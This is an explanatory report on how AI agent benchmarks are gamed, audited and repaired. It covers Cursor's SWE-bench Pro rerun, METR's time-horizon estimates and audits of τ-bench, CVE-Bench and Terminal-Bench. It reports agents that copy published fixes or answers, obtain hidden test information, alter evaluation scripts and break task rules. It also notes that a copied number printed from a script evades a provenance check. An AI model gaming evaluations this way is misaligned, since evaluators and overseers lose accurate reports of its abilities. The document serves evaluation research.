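Kirgis and colleagues also describe an agent that had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper. The instructions said to run the paper's scripts, but the agent read the results from text files that came with the code. The values were right, but this case is easier to judge than the others because the instructions specified the method. The method also mattered because people reproduce a result to find out whether the code produces it, and an agent that copies the published number would report success even if the code were broken.

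The grader receives only the number, so an evaluator has to trace where it came from. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, did this for five agents on tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. They checked whether each value in an answer appeared in the output of a command the agent had run, in a file or prompt it had read, or only in text it had typed. If the source remained unclear, a language model judged whether the task required a computation. They cleared the value if the task allowed a direct answer, and rejected a value only on a majority of three votes.

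By this standard, Claude Opus 5 had not done the required work in 1 of its 22 passes, and GPT-5.6 Sol had not done it in 10 of its 21. The researchers checked all of GPT-5.6 Sol's rejected runs by hand and agreed with every verdict. They also planted correct answers in runs that had passed the check. It caught 36 of the 38 answers planted without any computation, but only 2 of the 45 that a script had written out. An agent can therefore usually evade the check by putting a copied number in a script and printing it.

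### What happened when Cursor closed the routes

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own coding models, reported the largest effect of lookup in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain). An automated auditor read Claude Opus 4.8's 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed, and concluded that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. In 57% of runs, the agent had found the accepted change or the repaired file on the public web, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the repository's later history.

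Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for downloads from approved package sites. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1%, the agent could solve at least half of the 63% without retrieving the fix. In those runs it passed about 637 tasks, retrieving the fix for 401 and working out the other 236. With the routes closed, it passed about 534. Even if these included all 236 tasks it had worked out before and all 94 it had previously failed, the remaining 204 would have to be tasks for which it had earlier retrieved the fix. If the agent again solved the 236 and again failed the 94, it solved about three quarters of the 401 without these routes.

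The agent's score therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator counts retrieved fixes. It is 87% if they count as successes, about 32% if they count as failures, and just over 71% if those 401 runs are dropped. The last figure happens to be close to the 73.0% from the rerun. Of the four scores, the rerun's is the best evidence of how well the agent repairs bugs when it cannot find the fix. It could still be too high, because the agent may remember some fixes from training, or too low, because blocking the internet also blocks documentation.

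Closing the routes can also reverse a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8 percentage points with the routes open and trailed it by 4.5 with them closed.

Cursor may have an interest in this result, because it has a benchmark built from private code and Jain argues for such benchmarks. But the score of Cursor's own model on SWE-bench Pro fell by more than any other model's in the study, which makes a biased result less likely. The figures may not apply to other set-ups, because Cursor's copy of the benchmark predated changes that removed later history from SWE-bench's environments, and Jain found that agents looked for such shortcuts more often when told to work without stopping.

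The agents' behaviour also seems to have changed between model versions. When Cursor closed the routes, Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by less than one point, while Opus 4.8's fell by 14.1 points. This difference may help explain why CAISI found so few cases among older models. In Cursor's tests of GPT models, the drop did not grow in this way between versions.

### Three time horizons for one model

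The counting rule had an even larger effect in an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

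| How METR counts cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so scoring a few runs differently can change the estimate substantially. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

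Each rule also rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done the tasks honestly, which was often false for Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor's tests. Counting them as successes assumes that a model able to get past a long task's grader could also do the task. If a task would take a person two weeks and the model finds the answer in an hour, evaluators learn that it can find answers, but not whether it can sustain two weeks' work.

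METR used other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend to judge how dangerous GPT-5.6 Sol was. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### "A win is a win"

Some people would count all of these runs as successes. Kirgis and colleagues call this the "a win is a win" principle and raise it as an objection to their own view. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

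One premise is that outcomes are what matter in the real world. A company that pays for a bug fix may not care how the bug is fixed. But other people fixed the benchmark's bugs long ago, and the company needs fixes for its own bugs, most of which have no published fix. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the objection confuses evaluation with deployment. An evaluation has to predict how the agent will do in other settings, so success in one run isn't enough.

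Another premise is that finding an unforeseen shortcut is itself a sign of capability. Kirgis and colleagues accept that such successes show some capability, possibly an important one. A government worried about agents breaking out of test environments would want to know how good the agents are at finding weaknesses. This is a reason to report the successes as evidence of that skill, but not to include them in a score for fixing bugs.

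The argument also assumes that evaluators shouldn't dictate how an agent does a task. This is persuasive when the agent's method would work outside the test. When Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a customer's ticket so that it could change the flight, it used a route that the airline's written policy left open and that would have worked for a real customer. Kirgis and colleagues suggest asking whether a success would survive a small change of scaffold, environment or model capability. The upgrade would survive as long as the policy stayed the same, whereas copying a fix from the repository's later history would stop working if that history were deleted.

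The last premise is that separate evaluations can deal with any worries about safety or other settings. Kirgis and colleagues answer that evaluators need to study patterns of behaviour across many runs, which means reading logs. Cursor's results suggest that both sides are partly right. Cursor could learn from the logs which routes to close, but not how well the agent would do without them. In a separate evaluation with those routes closed, the agent scored 73.0%, far above the 32% it would have got if every retrieved fix had simply been counted as a failure.

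An unplanned route to the answer counts as success when the agent will have the same route in actual use and the people it works for would accept it. For example, an agent that looks up published fixes deserves credit if its job is to keep public packages up to date. A route that exists only because the task comes from a benchmark does not count.

### Successes that break a rule along the way

An agent can also use the right skill but skip a required step, such as an identity check. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They tested agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral. They scored each run on whether the agent achieved the goal, what the run cost, how well the agent served and informed the user, and whether it followed the rules and based its statements on data it had seen. Sediqin and colleagues report that Cao, Driouich and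 Thomas found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the reported successes.

These 27% to 78% of successes can still be evidence of skill. An agent that makes the right booking but takes the steps in the wrong order has shown that it can use the booking system. But if the claim is that the agent can serve customers under the airline's policy, following the procedure is part of the skill. A sensible employee would not think that getting the customer the right ticket excuses breaking the policy. Even a satisfied customer has reason to want identity checks, because a thief could call and impersonate them.

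The severity of a violation also matters. A false statement to a customer may do more harm than a skipped confirmation, but a single percentage for all violations doesn't distinguish between them. An evaluator who wants to fail runs for violations should therefore say which rules an agent must never break.

### State the rule, remove the route or report several scores

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what it may not do. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre rewrote its instructions for a hacking benchmark in which the agent had to exploit a particular vulnerability to cause a certain effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Some agents overloaded the server instead, and such successes made up 4.8% of the logs. CAISI had not told agents that they must use the vulnerability. It had also forbidden them to look up any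 further details about it, though it thought it reasonable for them to download the software's source code, as human researchers often do. The new instructions permit the download, forbid looking up analyses of the vulnerability, and warn that an attempt fails if it causes the effect in some other way.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of hacking tests tried to get around the rules, although each task stated them clearly. If an evaluator doesn't enforce a rule, agents that follow it are at a disadvantage because they give up a route that others use. Enforcing the rule means checking the logs, which takes extra work. A rule against recall is even harder to enforce, because a model may not be able to distinguish a fix it remembered from one it worked out, and the log may look the same in both cases.

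Removing an unplanned route works even if the agent ignores instructions not to use it. The evaluator can delete the later history, cut off the internet and remove stray answers from the environment. The main drawback is that this can also remove things a competent person would use. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. It now runs coding tests fully offline, but allows package installation and certain websites in hacking tests. Evaluators cannot run BrowseComp offline, so they have to block leaks one at a time, and Anthropic's first attempt missed some.

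Evaluators can remove only the unplanned routes they know about. CAISI discovered that it had left a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could open. Changing the environment also cannot remove what a model learned in training, so evaluators need bugs reported after the training data ended or code that was never public. Newer models' training data may include those bugs, so someone has to keep collecting new ones. Private code stays useful longer, but outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair.

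The third remedy is to allow the unplanned route and report the score under each counting rule, as METR did, so that readers can use the score that fits their purpose. A company whose agents will have internet access may want the score that includes lookups, while someone forecasting whether AI can solve new problems needs the score that excludes them. Sediqin and colleagues similarly leave the benchmark's score unchanged and publish their verdicts on the passes beside it.

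This takes the most work per run, because somebody has to classify how the agent reached each answer. CAISI uses language models for this, with a list of known shortcuts for each benchmark and examples of what does and does not count. People still have to check the results, and they can disagree. Several scores also make it easier for a company to advertise the highest one. If the scores are as far apart as METR's, readers mainly learn that the evaluation has not settled the question.

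The remedies work best together. The bug-fixing specification given earlier already closes the known routes, and the evaluator should also tell the agent not to search for a published fix. If the logs still showed that the agent had found the fix for the login bug, the evaluator could close that route and run the task again. This is fairer than assuming that the agent could or couldn't have repaired the login itself. Until the task is rerun, the evaluator should report two scores, one counting that run as a pass and the other counting it as a failure.

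## Checking and repairing an evaluation

Outsiders found many of the faults described so far, often after developers had published scores. The people who build an evaluation could catch some of them earlier. For example, running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the fault in τ-bench's refusal tasks before anyone relied on them.

Zhu and colleagues collected checks of this kind into a checklist. They drew on 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, and on faults that other researchers had reported. The checklist has three parts, which cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting. The reporting part includes naming the target skill, estimating the effect of known flaws and giving the uncertainty of the scores.

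They then applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In eight cases, the benchmark's creators had not acknowledged weaknesses in its design or implementation. The ten were not a random sample, but they were among the benchmarks people relied on most.

### Before release

An evaluator can start by comparing the written specification with the instructions, the reference solution and the grader. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two contradictions in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks. In one task, the agent was instructed to list drugs in SMILES, a text code for chemical structures, but the grader looked for the drugs' names. In another, the instructions specified one data file, but the reference solution used a different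 one. Human reviewers, including subject experts, had missed both contradictions over several rounds of review.

Tu and colleagues suggest that people who have written a solution stop noticing the choices they made and leave them out of the instructions. An expert who has not seen the reference solution should therefore attempt the task with only the instructions and tools that the agent will get. If the expert fails, the instructions may be missing something. If the expert succeeds in an unexpected way, the evaluator has a second correct solution for testing the grader.

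The evaluator should also run the reference solution in the real environment and grade it. A failure means something is broken, but the task can still be faulty if the solution passes, because the solution itself may be wrong. In nine of the τ-bench tasks discussed below, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy, and a grader that compares the agent's result with those actions will accept them.

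A damaged copy of the reference solution should fail. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on 36 of 106 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the reference solution still received full marks with one piece missing. Before blaming the tests, an evaluator would have to confirm that the missing piece was necessary. An agent that does nothing should also fail, unless the task only requires leaving everything unchanged.

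Simulated tools need their own tests. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined 34 tools across four benchmarks that are supposed to change data, and confirmed seven defects. In a clinical benchmark, the tool returns a message that a record has been updated, although by design it never writes anything, and the grader counts this message as evidence of success. The score therefore measures whether the agent sent the expected request. That may be enough for testing whether agents can write requests, but it is not evidence that any patient's record changed.

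Black and colleagues require evaluations submitted to the UK AI Security Institute to have fully automatic scoring and tests for every custom tool and grader. They recommend using a language model as a grader only to compare an answer with a known correct one. They discourage asking it to rate work on a numerical scale because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias.

The institute's minimum of one completed task per category is low for a large evaluation. The other tasks may still have wrong answer keys, so an evaluator with enough resources should run a reference solution for every task.

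### Pilot runs

Once several agents have attempted the tasks, some faults show up in the pattern of passes and failures. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking at easy tasks that every agent fails, which may be impossible, and at hard tasks that agents pass while failing easier ones, which may contain a shortcut. A hard task that even weak agents pass may also contain a shortcut. None of these patterns proves that a task is faulty. For instance, people find it easy to drag a slider into place, but agents may fail because they are bad at it.

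Kirgis and colleagues also looked for tasks that more capable agents fail relatively more often than weaker ones. A wrong answer key can cause this. For example, the key might require the agent to cancel a booking when the policy forbids it. An agent that applies the policy carefully will refuse and fail, while a careless one may cancel and pass.

Pilot runs can also show that an environment is unsuitable for testing agents at all. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could improve on the published results of scientific machine-learning benchmarks. The researchers first gave the agents the original code and data for 12 tasks. On five, agents gamed the evaluation, for example by reporting results for only a favourable part of the test data or by changing the evaluation script.

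Zhong and colleagues then rebuilt the set-up. They reproduced each published result, fixed the division between training and test data, and kept the test data away from the agent. A second agent computed the scores, and a third read the logs for signs of cheating and flagged no runs in the main study. A poor auditor could also flag nothing, so the researchers gave auditors from three model families the known cases of cheating from the pilot. All of them caught every case. The researchers also had other models re-audit half of the runs and checked a sample themselves. Because the main study used more tasks than the pilot, comparing the two does not show how much each change contributed.

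### Two repairs to CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the attacker cannot see query results, but can make the database pause if a condition is true and then time the response. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. The command could appear there even if the database never executed it, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overestimated performance by 32.5 percentage points, and they removed the error by correcting the check.

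Zhu and colleagues found another fault after noticing that agents passed one attack suspiciously often in trial runs. The agent was supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether the server had received a request. The agent was on the same network, so it could pass by contacting the server directly. When the researchers prevented this, success rates fell by 10%.

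A lower score alone does not show that a repair worked, because an overly strict check also lowers scores. An evaluator should test the repaired grader on a real attack, which should pass, and a fake one, which should fail. In this case, cybersecurity experts confirmed that the changes had reduced the overestimate.

### The audit of τ-bench Airline

Patterns in the scores indicate which tasks to examine, but usually somebody has to read the logs to find out what went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide first what they are looking for, because that determines which mistakes matter. A search for agents that delete databases should miss as few cases as possible, since people can easily discard the false alarms. Estimating how much a behaviour affects scores requires both few missed cases and few false alarms. The log also has to contain the full instructions and the grader's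 decision, or the reader cannot tell whether the agent broke a rule.

Their audit of τ-bench Airline covered 50 tasks and 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which better agents did relatively badly. From these logs they developed a set of instructions, or rubric, for two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, the models received the log, the airline's policy and the answer key, and worked through five steps:

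1. If the grader passed the run, stop.
2. If the agent clearly broke the written policy, stop.
3. If the agent ignored an essential part of the customer's request, and ambiguity does not explain this, stop.
4. Look for a fault in the task. The answer key may conflict with the policy or with the database, or it may accept only one of several reasonable readings of the request.
5. Blame the task only if the agent followed the policy and reasonably served the customer, and a fault from step 4 best explains the failure.

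The models had to cite evidence from the log. Kirgis and colleagues then checked every task by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Eight had ambiguous instructions. In one, the customer worried about a "wasted" certificate, but nothing defined what counted as wasting it. The other eight had database or grading errors, including a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

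Removing the 25 flawed tasks from the 50-task benchmark raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The flawed and sound halves are the same size, so the average on the flawed tasks must have been about 1.6%. On average, an agent could be expected to pass all five attempts on ten of the sound tasks and on fewer than one of the flawed ones.

Part of this difference comes from the method. The rubric is applied only to failed runs, so it can flag only tasks that agents fail, and removing any group of frequently failed tasks raises the average. Some of the flawed tasks may also be hard. Someone would have to correct them and rerun the agents to find out how many the agents can do.

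The first step of the rubric also prevents the auditor from finding false passes. An agent that left the database unchanged without looking up the ticket would pass a refusal task, and the auditor would stop there. Some of the 25 remaining tasks may have this weakness, in which case even the 40.0% could be too high. To find such cases, the auditor would need a second rubric for checking whether the agent did the required work in passed runs.

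### When auditors disagree

After finishing their audit, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that a team at Amazon had already audited the same 50 tasks by hand. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, flagging 20 and clearing 21. Of the other nine, five were flagged only by Kirgis and colleagues and four only by Amazon's team. Since each team flagged about half of the tasks, they would have agreed on about 25 by chance. Their agreement was about 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

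The language models flagged more tasks. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered flawed, but also 12 of the 25 they considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the flawed tasks and nine of the sound ones. It also flagged every task on the Amazon team's list.

The nine disagreements in 50 tasks are weaker evidence than they appear that "common sense" is too imprecise to serve as a standard of fairness, because two of them look more like oversights than different ideas of what is fair. Both involve tasks that only Kirgis and colleagues flagged, of which there were five. One task had a programming error that made the grader reject correct actions, which is hardly a matter of opinion. The other had what they describe as the same problem as the next task in the list, but Amazon's team flagged only that next task.

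Two of the five cases do require judgement, because the simulated customer departed from the intended conversation and reasonable people could disagree about whether a good agent should have coped. Common sense therefore works better for contradictions that anyone can check in the database or the policy than for instructions that readers might not agree are clear.

Two people should audit the tasks separately and then discuss the ones they disagree about, which would correct most oversights. If they still disagree about some tasks, the evaluator can publish the score with and without those tasks. In this example, one score would exclude the 20 tasks both teams flagged, and the other would exclude all 29 tasks either team flagged.

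### Objections to reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even carefully designed benchmarks need logs, because designers cannot foresee everything an agent will do. The history of Terminal-Bench 2.0 supports their argument. It went through human review, automated review and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, *Benchmarks as Software*, 2026).

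The same case also shows that log reading has limits. Of the 28 tasks that needed repair, 12 had broken after release because a package, a website or some other outside resource had changed. Better design, such as keeping copies of those resources, would have prevented some of these failures. Rerunning the reference solutions also finds such tasks more reliably than reading logs does. Logs are more useful when the grader rejects an agent's valid solution, because a reference solution that meets the grader's criteria will pass without revealing the fault.

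Another objection is that nobody can read thousands of long logs, so evaluators use language models to read them. Someone then has to evaluate the models' judgements, and so on without end. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specified behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is plausible, but GPT-5's 12 false alarms show that the easier task still produces many errors.

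In practice, the chain of judges can stop when a person checks a claim against something other than another judgement. If a model claims that the customer's date of birth in the answer key differs from the one in the database, anyone can compare the two. For vaguer claims, people can label a sample of logs that weren't used to write the rubric and measure how often the model is wrong, even if they occasionally disagree with each other. The field still lacks a standard procedure for log analysis, so Dubois, Zorer and colleagues propose one in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*.

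The third difficulty is cost. A log can contain a million tokens, and refining a rubric means reading many logs more than once. But a judge can process far fewer tokens than the agent's model, because it can read the log once at the end, while the agent's model has to process the growing conversation at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, its model processes about five million tokens, compared with 100,000 for a judge. The difference in price is smaller because developers can reuse much of the earlier computation.

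An evaluator with a fixed budget would probably do better to read one or two failed logs for each suspicious task before paying for more runs. More runs make a pass rate more precise, but they would never have revealed that τ-bench's answer keys conflicted with its policy. Additional runs become more valuable once the tasks are sound.

### What automated audits catch

Auditors can also find faults before any agent attempts the tasks. Tu and colleagues give a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment settings, and ask it to look for contradictions. They tried this on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BixBench, in which independent experts had corrected 24 issues. The best single model found 13, and five models together found 20. The whole audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes.

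The five models also produced 383 findings for those 50 tasks, many of them duplicates, so people still had to do some sorting. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to review all the findings that did not match the experts' list. Some were real problems that the experts had missed. All five models flagged a reference solution that silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned.

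Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built a similar system in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), and so did Buchanan and colleagues. Both systems can also read agents' logs. The table compares them with Tu and colleagues' audit and the τ-bench judges. Each was checked against a list of faults that people had confirmed or repaired.

| Audit | Known faults | Share found | Share of flags that were on the list |
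|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, best single model | 24 issues in BixBench | 54% | 39% |
| Tu and colleagues, five models | The same 24 | 83% | Not given |
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | 21 issues in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67% | 58% |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71% | 57% |
| Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 | 25 tasks in τ-bench Airline | 92% | 66% |
| Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same 25 | 96% | 73% |

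The highest detection rates are the least trustworthy, because Kirgis and colleagues made their own list after seeing the models' results, and Buchanan and colleagues' system helped to choose the 28 tasks that maintainers repaired. The experts and maintainers behind the other two lists worked independently of the audits. Measured against their lists, an audit with one model may miss a third to a half of the faults that people find. The last column probably understates the audits' accuracy, since a real fault that people had overlooked counts as a false alarm.

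Buchanan and colleagues also ran a fairer test on 34 randomly chosen tasks from a draft of another collection, Harbor-Index. People reviewed every task, including those the system had not flagged. They confirmed 12 of the system's 14 flags but also found faults it had missed, such as a wrong reference answer and a grader that could give different results on different runs.

At these error rates, the number of flagged tasks is only a rough estimate of the number of faulty ones. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major issues in 25.7% of them, and in 20.6% of the tasks from agent and tool-use benchmarks. People have checked only a small part of these findings.

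Reproducing a suspected fault in a test run gives stronger evidence that it is real. *Veritas* counted a task in Agents' Last Exam as faulty only if its grader had accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one in a test run. This was true of 27 of 82 tasks. Across the benchmarks it covered, graders were too lenient more often than too strict.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects in simulated tools, their checker missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they analysed, the checker had a rule that covered the defect but never tried an input that would have revealed it. Planting a few known defects takes little effort and helps auditors estimate how much an audit is likely to miss.

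### Repairing a benchmark that people already use

An evaluator who finds a faulty task can delete it, as Kirgis and colleagues did in their analysis, or repair it. Deletion is quicker, but it changes the mix of tasks. Deleting the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 would have removed 19 hard tasks, seven medium ones and two easy ones. The maintainers instead repaired them and released version 2.1.

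The most common fault was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests, which affected 57% of the 28 tasks. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but its tests also required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention. The maintainers added that requirement to the instructions. They could have removed it from the tests instead, but then the task would no longer have checked that the agent left the data unchanged. Either repair is fair to the agent, so the choice depends on the skill the task is meant to test.

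For tasks with too little time or memory, the maintainers raised the limits to at least one and a half times what the reference solution and tests needed. This makes the tasks feasible but doesn't establish how fast an agent should be. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 still ran out of time. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with the simpler Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. A repaired benchmark therefore still needs to state its time limit and justify it.

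Some benchmark designs are hard to repair. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for ways to score without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. They had a coding agent fix the flaws, which blocked nearly all of the original exploits, and then searched again. The share of tasks that could be exploited had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Repeated rounds of searching and fixing reduced that share to below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them.

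The benchmarks that remained exposed had riskier designs, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. Small patches could not separate the two, so maintainers would have to rebuild that part of the benchmark. The repeated search also shows why it is not enough to confirm that a repair stops the original exploit.

Repairing a benchmark can also change earlier results. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions of Terminal-Bench, scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and agents moved up to three places in the ranking, though the overall order stayed much the same. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the change on the repaired tasks. Agents had passed each of these five at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterwards. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version, partly because some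 repairs made tasks stricter and agents that rarely solve hard tasks gain little when those tasks become solvable.

Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbering every release and publishing a record of what changed. Otherwise, a company that compares a new agent's score on version 2.1 with an old agent's score on version 2.0 could mistake the effect of the repairs for progress. It should run the old agent again on version 2.1. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend publishing a list of each benchmark's known faults and having developers release their logs, with restricted access where necessary.
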